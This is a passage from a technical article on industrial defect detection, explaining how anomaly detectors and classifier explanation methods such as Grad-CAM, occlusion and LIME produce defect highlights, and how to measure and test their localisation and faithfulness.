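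A factory can reduce false alarms by adding more varied good images to the memory bank. However, this makes some defects easier to miss, because a defect that resembles a harmless variation will then be close to a stored patch. The same happens if someone accidentally includes a defective product among the good ones. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* limits the effect of a single bad entry by averaging the distances to the nine nearest entries. Suppose a scratched patch matches one such entry exactly but is 5.0 away from each of the next eight. The nearest distance is zero, so the original method would miss the scratch. The average is 40/9, or about 4.4, which is still above the threshold of 3.0. The paper's method also lets people correct the memory bank without retraining the network.

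Some real defects differ too little from good products to stand out. SuperADD often missed very thin scratches on metal and single hairs in fruit jelly, although it found tiny defects on rice and walnuts. Each value on its map covers a square about 26 pixels wide in the original photograph, so a hair may change only a small part of that square.

### Marking a part that is absent

PatchCore's tolerance for movement makes missing parts harder to find. Suppose a circuit board lacks a capacitor and the empty space looks like the bare board around it. The memory bank contains many patches of bare board, so the distance is small and the space gets no highlight. PatchCore does not check whether bare board belongs there. A comparison with a fixed reference would find the missing capacitor easily if the board was well aligned. SuperADD has a similar weakness. Roming and colleagues say it can miss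 broken-off pieces of wall plugs and empty vials, for example.

On the circuit board, the right place to mark is clear. Sugawara and Imamura describe a bag of loose screws with one screw missing. The screw could have been anywhere in the bag, so even a person could not decide where to mark its absence. They also describe a breakfast box that contains three oranges instead of two oranges and an apple, where no single orange is the wrong one. The researchers call such anomalies "unpicturable" because no map can represent them properly. EfficientAD's map failed to show the anomaly in both examples.

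Their method, PUAD, adds a score for the image as a whole. It averages each feature over all positions, which gives a single list of numbers y for the image, and measures how far this is from the lists for good products:

M(y) = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here μ is the average list for good products, and Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together, among those products. A deviation counts for more if good products hardly vary in that feature. PUAD rescales this score and EfficientAD's so that zero is typical for a good product, then adds them. In tests, this improved detection most for the bags of screws and added only about 0.1 milliseconds per image.

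The averaging discards all positions, so the operator does not learn where to look. Suppose a bag scores 0.3 on the map and 4.1 for the image as a whole. The total of 4.4 might be well above the threshold, but nothing on the map stands out. An operator who expects every fail to come with a highlight could mistake this for a false alarm. The software would need to show that the verdict concerns the whole bag.

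The creators of test datasets face the same difficulty. For the missing screw, they marked the entire bag as the area a highlight should cover. Fučka and colleagues report that most comparable papers omit localisation results for the dataset containing these bags because the markings are ambiguous. As a result, there is less published evidence about highlights for missing and wrongly combined parts than for scratches and dents.

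Newer methods try to represent the parts of a product and the rules they should follow. *UniSLAD* (2026) handles damage and faulty arrangements within one framework. *NeSyLAD* (Dahmardeh, Saadatpour and Setti, 2025) divides the image into components, derives rules about them and produces explanations that people can read. For a bag of screws, a sentence such as "one short screw missing" would be easier to check than a coloured area, because the operator could count the screws.

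Counting parts does not catch every faulty arrangement. *TMUAD* (2025) adds a memory bank of text to help detect them, but it missed a fault in a box of pushpins that should have had one pin in each compartment. The total number of pins was right, but one compartment held two. The method also missed wires that were out of line with their ports. For the wires, a mark on the connection would show an operator exactly where to look.

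## Producing a highlight with a model trained on labelled defects

Most classifiers return a class and a score but no location. *An Explainable AI-Based Deep Learning Framework with Spatial and Multi-Head Attention* (Saleh, Konyar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the Pirelli tyre factory in İzmit, Turkey. It detects air bubbles between layers of rubber, using images from a laser technique that records how the tyre's surface deforms under stress. It correctly classified 96% of 1,162 test images, half of which showed bubbles.

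The team applied Grad-CAM and SHAP to the trained classifier to get a highlight. Both methods produce an attribution map, a heatmap that estimates which parts of the image influenced the output.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, small grids whose values show how strongly a certain pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still has positions, because its patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects. It gives each feature map a weight and then adds the maps together:

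αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the classifier's score for one class, such as "scratch", before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which y changes as that value increases. Z is the number of positions in the grid, so the weight αₖ is the average gradient for feature map k. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and L(i, j) is the resulting value at that position in the attribution map.

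Suppose the last layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps. Map 1 responds to thin bright lines and map 2 to smooth metal.

| Position | Map 1 | Gradient 1 | Map 2 | Gradient 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

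The gradients for map 1 average 0.5, so bright lines raise the score for "scratch". The gradients for map 2 average −0.2, so smooth metal lowers the score. At the top right, map 1 has a value of 4 and map 2 has a value of 1. The weighted sum there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the highlight falls at that position.

ReLU sets the two negative values to zero because they are evidence against a scratch. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the map sometimes marked more than the class in question. But if every weighted sum is negative, the map is blank.

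In some networks, the final score is a weighted sum of the average of each feature map, and the Grad-CAM map before ReLU divides that score exactly among the positions. In other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation, because it treats everything after the feature maps as if it were such a weighted sum. A variant named HiResCAM multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first, which would give 0.4 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 at the top right.

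Software usually rescales the finished map so that its highest value is 1. A map with a peak of 0.018 then looks as red as one with a peak of 1.8, so the operator can't use the colour to judge how serious the defect is or how certain the model is.

### Defects smaller than a grid cell

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer has 14 by 14 positions. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A defect 4 pixels wide and 4 high fills about 6% of that square, and the map cannot show where in the square it lies. As with PatchCore, enlarging the map adds no detail.

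The same grid laid over one of Müller and colleagues' chocolate moulds would have cells of about 84 by 44 pixels, roughly nine times the area of a defect. A highlight this coarse could still be useful, since the operator would have to search only one cell in 196. It would help little where a harmless stain and a crack lie side by side.

Grids can be much coarser than this. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compares four classifiers for wafer maps, which show the working and faulty chips on a disc of silicon. The classifiers sort the faults into patterns such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster in the centre. The last layer of one network has only 2 by 2 positions, so Grad-CAM could point to nothing smaller than a quarter of the wafer.

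An engineer can use feature maps from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps are worse at separating classes. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* describes a compromise, LTGrad-CAM, which adds information from early layers and suppresses background noise. According to the same 2026 paper, another variant, Grad-CAM++, localises small objects better.

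Vision transformers, a newer type of network, divide the image into patches and calculate how much information each patch passes to the others. Attention Rollout combines these amounts across all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the result. Jia and colleagues' transformer divided the same small wafer images into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 4 by 4 pixels. Its highlights followed the faulty chips better than Grad-CAM's did on two convolutional networks, but its balanced accuracy was 80%, compared with 90% for those networks. Attention Rollout also gives the same map for every class, so it can't separate evidence for a scratch from evidence for a stain.

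### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is easier to explain than Grad-CAM. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The influence of a place is the score before covering it minus the score afterwards. Suppose a classifier gives a metal plate a score of 0.92 for "scratch":

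| Covered area | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Reflection | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Plain metal | 0.93 | −0.01 |

The highlight falls on the scratch because covering it lowers the score most. If covering the reflection had lowered the score most, an engineer would have reason to suspect that the model relies on glare.

Zeiler and Fergus found that a strong response inside the network does not always influence the result much. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Covering part of an image can also change the most probable class. When a square hid the face of a Pomeranian but left a ball visible, the classifier's answer changed from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

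The size of the square limits the detail of the map. A large square may cover both a scratch and a reflection, but a small one may leave enough of the scratch visible to keep the score high. The fill can also affect the score, because a grey square on polished metal is unlike anything in the training images. Jia and colleagues raise a similar concern that blanking out chips on a wafer may create patterns that no real wafer has.

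RISE covers many places at once with random masks. It runs the classifier on thousands of masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. Places that were often visible when the score was high become bright. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, each made from an 8-by-8 grid.

LIME, a surrogate method, also hides random combinations of areas, but then fits a simple formula to the results. It first divides the image into segments of similar colour or texture. The formula for the plate might be:

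score = 0.30 + 0.57 × (scratch visible) + 0.04 × (reflection visible)

Each item in brackets is 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The formula approximates the classifier near this one image, and the highlight marks the segments with the largest weights. SHAP also hides parts of the image, and it averages the change each part makes to the classifier's output over many combinations of the other parts.

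Occlusion, RISE and LIME need only the image and the model's score. *XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2024) calls such methods model-agnostic because they don't use the model's internal values. A factory could apply them to a purchased inspection system that reports a score but does not give access to the network.

### Cost, detail and stability

Grad-CAM needs one run of the classifier and part of a backward calculation to obtain the gradients. Occlusion needs one run for every position of the square. A 32-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels across a 224 × 224-pixel image has 25 × 25 = 625 positions, so at 10 milliseconds per run, one map takes about six seconds.

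Published times vary with the hardware and settings, but Grad-CAM is consistently much faster than LIME and Score-CAM. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) reports 0.29 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and 50.5 for LIME. LIME took 28.6 seconds on aerial and satellite images in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), and 4.4 seconds on a fast graphics processor in *Inpainting Insights* (2026). Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM uses feature maps, but it runs the classifier many times. It averaged 3.4 seconds in *Fusion-CAM* (2026), compared with 0.02 for Grad-CAM.

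The shaver inspection described by Sapoutzoglou and colleagues takes at most a second per image, so LIME would be too slow to run on every product. But many factories need a highlight only for products that the model fails. In the invented batch of 1,000 products, the model fails 65. Producing maps for those 65 would take 55 minutes at 50.5 seconds each, or 19 seconds at 0.29 seconds each.

*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies from industry and medicine, found that gradient-based methods suit near real-time inspection but locate defects only coarsely. Perturbation-based methods, which alter the image, and surrogate methods give more detail but need more computation and are less robust. The review does not identify a best method overall.

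The extra detail does not guarantee an accurate highlight. Jia and colleagues also tested their methods on product photographs in which people had outlined the defects. They measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlight and the defect divided by the total area they cover together. On three networks, Grad-CAM scored between 0.10 and 0.14, and RISE between 0.16 and 0.21. Attention Rollout on the transformer scored highest, at 0.24. If a highlight is the same size as the defect, a score of 0.2 means that only a third of the highlight lies on the defect.

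A method is stable if it gives nearly the same map for the same image, or for one that differs only slightly. Grad-CAM contains no random step, so repeating it on the same image gives the same map. LIME selects its combinations at random, and in the mammography comparison its maps differed substantially over five runs on one image, while SHAP's differed less. Using more samples makes the map steadier but increases the computing time in proportion.

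A stable highlight can still be useless. Jia and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the wafer images, added noise, and found that most highlights changed little. But on one of the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM put almost the same red patch in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the pattern of faults. An operator who saw the patch in the same place every day might think it was reliable because it was consistent.

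### Two highlights for one verdict

Another of Jia and colleagues' networks correctly recognised the pattern on a wafer with a cluster of faulty chips in the centre. Occlusion marked the centre, but Grad-CAM marked the lower left corner, far from the cluster. An operator given only the Grad-CAM version would have seen a correct verdict with a highlight in the wrong place.

The methods may disagree in this case because Grad-CAM did not reflect what the classifier used. But methods can disagree even when each works as intended, because they measure different things. Suppose a plate has two scratches, and either one is enough for a high score. If LIME tries all four combinations of visible and hidden scratches equally often, the best-fitting formula for the score is 0.3 + 0.4 × (left visible) + 0.4 × (right visible).

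| Visible scratches | Classifier's score | Score from LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Left only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Right only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Covering either scratch alone leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion highlights neither. LIME gives each scratch a weight of 0.4 and highlights both, although its formula is off by 0.2 in every row. SHAP would also give each scratch 0.4. LIME's map is more useful here for an operator who needs to find the damage, even though occlusion correctly measures the effect of covering each scratch alone.

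Engineers can use several methods together to investigate a model. *Diagnosing Shortcut Learning in CNN-Based Photovoltaic Fault Recognition from RGB Images* (2026) combines LIME, occlusion and a gradient-based method to find out whether classifiers for solar-panel faults rely on the background. Operators have less time to compare highlights, and if two conflicted, they would have two places to check and no way to tell which highlight was more reliable. It makes more sense for engineers to choose one method for them beforehand.

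### Detectors and segmentation models

An object detector draws a box around each suspected defect and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, which produces an outline of the defect. If the plant fails every product that has a box above a set confidence, the verdict and the highlight come from the same result, so every failed product has a box. If a separate classifier gives the verdict, the two models can disagree, and the operator may see a fail with no box.

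These models learn where defects are from people's annotations. To train a detector, someone has to draw a box around every defect in the training images and name its type. For a segmentation model, they have to mark the defect's exact pixels. In *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, Clement, Nguyen and colleagues used 1,242 photographs of power lines in which people had outlined 8,987 cables and towers. At one minute per outline, that many outlines would take about 150 hours.

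Thin objects are difficult to outline even with such annotations. Clement and colleagues' model scored between 0.91 and 0.95 in intersection over union for towers, but only 0.55 for cables. If the outline of a tower 100 pixels wide is one pixel too wide on each side, the score is still 0.98. The same error on a cable or scratch 3 pixels wide would lower it to 3/5, or 0.6. The team widened the annotations of thin objects and labelled things that the model confused with them, such as road markings. This raised the score for cables to 0.58.

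Labelling an image with a defect class takes much less work than outlining the defect. *Analysis of defect localization in images employing explainability methods* therefore treats a classifier with an attribution map as a preliminary form of object detection. Selvaraju and colleagues made boxes from Grad-CAM maps by keeping everything above 15% of the map's maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected area. On everyday photographs, the class was wrong for 30% of images, and either the class or the box was wrong for 57%. The method draws only one box per class, so if a product had two separate scratches, one would be left unmarked.

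A factory can also use attribution maps as rough annotations, have people correct them, and then train a segmentation model on them. If the maps consistently miss one end of a crack and nobody corrects this, the new model may learn to miss it too.

A box can be in the right place without showing why the model classified the area as defective. Suppose a detector labels a dark line as a crack, but the operator recognises it as a pencil mark. The box doesn't show whether the model responded to the line's darkness, shape or position near an edge.

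Clement and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and four related methods to their segmentation model for this reason. Each map took 3 to 53 seconds to produce, on top of the time needed for the outline. The maps showed that the model used some of the background as well as the object. In complicated scenes, where other things resembled the target, the model used the background less and its outlines were worse. The outlines alone would have shown the errors, but not the change in how the model used the background.

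### Choosing a method

The table compares the options for a factory that has labelled defects. The times are for producing the highlight after the verdict, and can be considerably longer on slower hardware.

| Labels available | Method | Defect size | Extra time per image | What the highlight can claim to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class for each image, with access to the network | Grad-CAM | At least about one grid cell, often 16 pixels or more | From hundredths of a second to a few seconds | Roughly where the network found features that raised the score |
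| A class for each image, with access only to the score | Occlusion or RISE | About the size of the covered area | Seconds to minutes, depending on the number of runs | Places where covering the image changes the score |
| A class for each image, with access only to the score | LIME | About the size of one segment | About 4 to 50 seconds in the comparisons above | Segments with the most weight in a simple approximation of the model |
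| A box around each defect | Object detector | Small, if the defect remains visible at the model's image size | None | Where the model places a defect of a named type, but not why |
| An outline of each defect | Segmentation model | Small, though thin defects are difficult | None | Which pixels the model assigns to the defect, but not why |

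## Testing the highlight before operators rely on it

A highlight can be in the wrong place, or it can be in the right place without reflecting what the model used. Builders test localisation accuracy by comparing highlights with defects that people have outlined. Nobody can outline what a model used, so builders test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the image or the model and recording how the score or the highlight changes.

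### Measuring overlap with the defect

For a highlight H and a defect D, intersection over union (IoU), which Jia and colleagues used to compare attribution maps, is:

IoU = |H ∩ D| / |H ∪ D|

The pixel-level F1 score combines precision, the share of the highlight that lies on the defect, with recall, the share of the defect that the highlight covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

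Both measures need a highlight with a definite edge, so someone must first choose a threshold for the map. Pixel-level AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defective pixel has a higher value on the map than a randomly chosen intact one, with ties counting as half. A map that is no better than chance scores 0.5. *Multi-AD* (2026) distinguishes this from image-level AUROC, which measures how well the model separates defective products from good ones, regardless of where it locates the defects. A buyer who reads "99% AUROC" in a brochure should ask which of the two it refers to.

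All these measures count pixels, so large defects dominate them. Per-region overlap (PRO) gives every defect the same weight. It is the average share of each defect that the highlight covers:

PRO = (1/K) × Σₖ |H ∩ Dₖ| / |Dₖ|

Here K is the number of defects and Dₖ is one of them.

Suppose a photograph of a metal plate has a million pixels. A stain covers 9,900 of them and a hairline crack covers 100. One highlight marks the whole stain but not the crack, and another marks the crack and half of the stain. Neither marks any intact metal. In each highlight, all the marked pixels have the same high value and all the others have the same low value.

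| Measure | Whole stain, no crack | Crack and half the stain |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Pixel-level F1 | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| Pixel-level AUROC | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| PRO | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first highlight scores better on every measure except PRO, although it misses the crack entirely. On this plate the omission may not matter, because the operator can reject the plate for the stain. It matters more if the stain and the crack are on different plates. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of calculating precision and recall over the pixels of all test images together. With this method, the F1 score for the two plates would still be 0.995, but the operator would have no useful mark on the cracked plate.

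A highlight that covers the whole product gets a perfect PRO score because it covers every defect. Researchers therefore calculate PRO at many thresholds, plot it against the share of intact pixels marked, and report the area under this curve (AU-PRO) up to a limit such as 5%. On the metal plate, 5% of the intact pixels is 49,500 pixels, almost five times the combined area of both defects. Highlights much larger than the defect can therefore still get a good AU-PRO.

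### Results on MVTec AD 2

Scores on the older test sets are close to perfect. *Kaputt* (2025) cites AUROC values of 99.9% on MVTec AD and 99.5% on VisA, two widely used collections of product photographs. These scores are partly due to the tidy conditions in the photographs. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD that replaces the original backgrounds with random textures. On this version, the performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. The maps also contained more noise, especially in the corners of the image, which show only background.

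*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product. Some products are transparent or overlap, and some have extremely small defects. Models train only on images of good products and must then locate the defects in new images. None of the methods in the original evaluation reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

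MVTec, the machine-vision company behind the dataset, does not publish the annotations for some of the test images. Researchers submit their maps to its server, which makes it harder to tune a method to those annotations. The 2025 and 2026 competitions on this dataset used pixel-level F1, averaged over the eight products, so entrants also had to choose a threshold. The table gives results published by Heckler-Kram and colleagues and by Roming and colleagues for ISVL (the best valid 2025 entry), SuperADD and two older detectors.

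| Method | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, familiar and unfamiliar lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The new methods score far higher than the old ones, but the scores do not show how much of the gain comes from better maps and how much from better thresholds. Results also vary widely between products. In familiar lighting, SuperADD scored 88% on fabric, 74% on rice, 26% on wall plugs and 12% on metal cans. On the public test images of cans, it scored zero. Roming and colleagues describe the defects in those images as barely visible, so an operator might not have been able to confirm them even with a perfect outline. Builders can learn more from the result for the product most like their own than from the average.

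Good verdicts do not guarantee good highlights. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results by lighting condition for two versions of that model on MVTec AD 2. Under one change of lighting, tested only on vials, image-level AUROC, which measures the verdicts, rose by 7 points in one version and 12 in the other, while AU-PRO, which measures the highlights, fell by 9 and 13 points. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 15 defective images and at most 12 good ones per product and condition. But a factory that changed its lamps and then checked only the verdicts could conclude that the system had improved when its highlights had become worse.

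Even a separate F1 score for each product does not show how many defects are marked. An F1 of 57% could mean that every highlight covers its whole defect but is two and a half times the defect's size. If all defects are the same size, it could also mean that 40% of them are outlined perfectly and the other 60% are not marked at all. Operators could work well with the first system but not with the second.

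### Estimating the misplaced-highlight rate

A team can measure directly how often its own highlights are in the wrong place:

misplaced-highlight rate = correct fails with a misplaced highlight / all correct fails

A correct fail is a defective product that the model fails. In the invented batch, the model misplaced the highlight on 4 of its 16 correct fails, a rate of 25%. Dividing by all 65 failed products would give a misleadingly low 6%, because the other 49 are false alarms, which contain no defect to highlight. Misses don't belong in the calculation either, because the system doesn't highlight them. The team should report false alarms and misses separately.

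People should first annotate the defects before seeing the highlights, which could influence where they draw the outlines. Annotators also overlook things. In one failure case in *MATCH* (2026), the annotation omits a small foreign object in the corner of an image. A highlight on such an object would count as misplaced even though it marks something real. Someone should therefore re-examine the product whenever a highlight appears wrong, and also for some of the highlights that appear right, so that corrections don't all favour the model.

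The team also has to decide what counts as a hit, preferably before it sees any results. Requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 would be too strict for thin defects. If a scratch is 100 pixels long and 3 wide, and the highlight covers it with a band of the same length but 12 pixels wide, the IoU is 300/1,200, or 0.25. Yet an operator who looked at the band would see the scratch. Accepting any contact with the defect is too lenient, because a highlight over the entire product would always count as a hit.

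A more practical rule is that the highlight must include enough of the defect for an operator to recognise it, and must be small enough to check at a glance. For a scratch, this might mean marking at least 20 pixels of its length and no more than 1% of the image. The right numbers depend on the product and the screen. If the software shows several marks, the team should also count how often the mark the operator will look at first is on the defect. If the software draws five boxes and only the last is on the crack, the operator may stop looking before reaching it.

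Small samples give very uncertain rates. With 4 misplaced highlights out of 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 50%. With 100 out of 400, it runs from about 21% to 29%. If a team finds no misplaced highlights among 60 correct fails, the true rate could still be around 5%. It also helps to calculate the rate for each type of defect, since a system that always highlights stains correctly but usually misplaces the highlight on cracks can have an acceptable overall rate.

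Few new production lines can supply 400 defective products. One option is to make artificial images in which the position of the defect is known. *FLASH* (Das, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to add a defect to a photograph of a good product. It then compares the two images to find the altered area, cuts out the defect and blends it into photographs of other good products. A few generated defects can so provide many test images, each with an exact outline of the defect.

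The team used such images to set verdict thresholds for detectors on MVTec AD 2. On real defects, the resulting verdicts had an image-level F1 score of 78.1%, compared with 83.6% for thresholds set with real defects. This is encouraging for setting thresholds, but it doesn't show that highlights fall on real defects as often as on artificial ones. A builder can use artificial images to find obvious problems early and should estimate the misplaced-highlight rate again when real defects become available.

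### Choosing the display threshold

The threshold for displaying parts of the map can differ from the threshold for the verdict. Suppose the model fails any plate whose map exceeds 3.0. On one plate, the map reaches 5.0 at a harmless fibre and 3.4 at a crack.

| Display threshold | What the software marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | The fibre | Misplaced highlight |
| 3.0 | The fibre and the crack | The crack is marked, but the fibre has the higher value |
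| 1.0 | The fibre, the crack and a fifth of the plate | The crack is marked, but the operator has a large area to search |

If the display threshold is above the verdict threshold, some failed products may have no mark. If it is below, products that pass may have marks, which the software has to hide or explain. A threshold can also cut off part of a defect in the highlight. Roming and colleagues show a metal sheet on which SuperADD detected a scratch, but the highlight showed only part of it because the threshold was unsuitable.

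Lowering the threshold can reduce the misplaced-highlight rate without improving the map, because larger marks are more likely to include the defect. A team comparing two systems should therefore consider both the rate and the area marked. The team should also choose the threshold on one set of products and measure the rate on another. Otherwise the threshold may be fitted to the test images, making the rate look better than it is.

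### Guaranteeing coverage with conformal methods

Conformal methods are statistical procedures for choosing a threshold so that the average error on new cases stays below a limit. To apply one here, a team collects n correct fails with annotated defects, known as the calibration set. It then lowers the display threshold until the number of misplaced highlights m satisfies this condition:

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

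α is the highest acceptable rate of misplaced highlights. If α is 10%, the team can accept 9 misplaced highlights in 99 images, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 10%. The 1 added to the 9 is there in case the next highlight is misplaced. With 16 images the team can accept none, because even one would give 2/17, or about 12%. With fewer than 9 images, no threshold can satisfy the condition.

The team can also limit the average share of the defect that the highlight leaves uncovered. It then replaces m with the sum of the uncovered shares. A defect that is 30% uncovered adds 0.3 to the sum.

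The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new product must be like a random draw from the same source as the calibration products. A worn tool that produces a new type of crack violates this assumption, and so does a change in lighting. If the threshold is calibrated on artificial defects, the guarantee covers only artificial defects.

Lowering the threshold must also never turn a hit into a miss. Software that displays only the largest marked area breaks this condition, because a lower threshold can make a harmless patch the largest. A hit rule that limits the size of the mark breaks it too. The team therefore has to calibrate with a rule based only on whether the mark includes enough of the defect, and check the size of the marks afterwards.

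Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many calibration sets and many products, so a particular threshold can do somewhat worse. It does not apply to each type of defect separately, so all nine misplaced highlights in the example could be on hairline cracks. It does not cover defective products that the model passes. It also sets no limit on the area marked. If the map is poor, the procedure may reach the target by marking most of the product, which would leave the operator to search almost everything.

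Images of good products alone cannot guarantee coverage, because they contain no information about how high a real crack will score. SuperADD sets its threshold from such images, and that threshold can limit how much intact material the software marks.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests measure a highlight's faithfulness by hiding the areas it marks most strongly and running the model again. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a plate a score of 0.92 for "scratch". Hiding the 2% of the image that the highlight marks most strongly lowers the score to 0.35, while hiding a random 2% leaves it at 0.90. The classifier evidently depends on something in the highlighted area. If the score had stayed at 0.90 in both cases, the builder would have reason to doubt the highlight, even if it marked the scratch perfectly. Testers usually hide more of the image in steps and plot the score. The faster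 the score falls, the more faithful the highlight appears to be.

As with occlusion, the score may fall because of the grey patch and not because the scratch is gone. Comparing the result with random patches of the same size and shape helps, but a patch on a scratch may still disturb the classifier differently from one on plain metal. Another option is to remove the highlighted areas from all training images and retrain the classifier, but this tests a new model, which may have learned to use different evidence from the one in the factory.

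Covering a scratch with a grey square may raise an anomaly detector's score, because the square is itself abnormal. It makes more sense to replace the marked area with the same area from a photograph of a good product, provided the two images are aligned and similarly lit. Otherwise, the detector could flag a visible seam as an anomaly.

Redundant evidence causes a different error. On the plate with two scratches, either one was enough for a high score, so a tester who hides areas in steps would see the score fall only when both are hidden.

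Deletion tests also favour methods such as occlusion and RISE, which themselves produce maps by hiding parts of the image. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* credits perturbation methods such as SHAP, LIME and RISE with strong fidelity (faithfulness). Where fidelity is measured by deletion, part of their lead may come from this similarity. A builder can reduce the advantage by filling the hidden areas differently in the test than when producing the map.

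### Model-randomisation checks

In a model-randomisation check, the tester keeps the image unchanged and replaces the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, often one layer at a time from the output backwards, and produces the map again after each step. The randomised classifier can no longer detect scratches, so if the map still looks almost the same, it probably reflects the edges in the photograph or the structure of the network rather than what the classifier learned.

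This check can expose a highlighting method that acts as an edge detector. The scratch may be the only strong edge on a polished plate, so such a method would mark it accurately and pass a localisation test, even if the classifier based its verdicts on glare.

The plain background also makes the check harder to interpret. If a scratch is the only visible feature, even a randomised network may respond to it most strongly, and a faithful map of that network could mark the scratch. An unchanged map is more informative when the image also contains harmless edges, such as holes, lettering or a seam. The result can also depend on the display, because two maps with opposite signs look identical if the software shows only the size of each value. A tester should therefore compare the raw maps too.

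The check can rule out a method, but passing it does not show that the method's highlights are faithful. A method that produced a different random pattern for every set of parameters would pass, even though its maps would be useless. The check is best done early because it needs no annotated defects and can rule out a method before anyone spends weeks outlining scratches.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

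A model can reach the right verdict using evidence that will not be reliable later. Kauffmann and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In the industrial example described earlier, their simple detector, D2Neighbors, missed far more defects after a new resizing method smoothed out the fine image detail it partly relied on.

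The team found the dependence by extending an ordinary heatmap. They used a mathematical transformation to rewrite each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, then converted it back, unchanged, before passing it to the detector. This let them divide the anomaly score among the waves as well as among the pixels, and trace the background's contribution to the finest patterns.

The team then tried to fix the problem by blurring the images slightly before the detector received them, which removed the finest patterns. The table shows F1 scores for verdicts, averaged over five kinds of product.

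| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore compares network features instead of pixels but was still affected, though less than D2Neighbors. How a detector adds up differences also matters. D2Neighbors squares the difference at each pixel, which gives more weight to large differences at a defect than to small ones in the background. With unsquared differences, its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74.

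The team tested one software change on five products, which it selected because D2Neighbors did well on them. Blurring helped on those products, but it could erase a hairline scratch on another. Kauffmann and colleagues also attribute the additional misses to lower anomaly scores on all images. A new threshold might have recovered some of these defects, but only if someone had noticed that the scores had changed. They conclude that good results on available test data don't guarantee a robust detector, which is well supported because both detectors had an F1 of 0.92 before the change.

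Another of their experiments suggests an easier check. A classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays had a balanced accuracy of 89% on images from two sources, but on images from the more varied source alone, it raised false alarms on 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The classifier relied on a general image model that treated scans as similar when they had similar text on them. A factory could likewise separate its results by camera, shift or supplier. A large difference would show engineers where to look for the cause.

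An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), measured the effect by comparing explanation maps with outlines of the actual anomalies. Every detector sometimes relied on the wrong evidence, each in its own way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem, presumably because their different errors partly cancelled out. The comparison works only if the maps accurately show what the detector relied on. Otherwise, a highlight outside the defect may come from a fault in the explanation method rather than in the detector.

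### Acting on the results

The two tests together have four possible outcomes, each of which calls for a different response.

| Localisation | Faithfulness | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Show the highlight to operators. Repeat both tests after any change to the camera, lighting, image software or model. |
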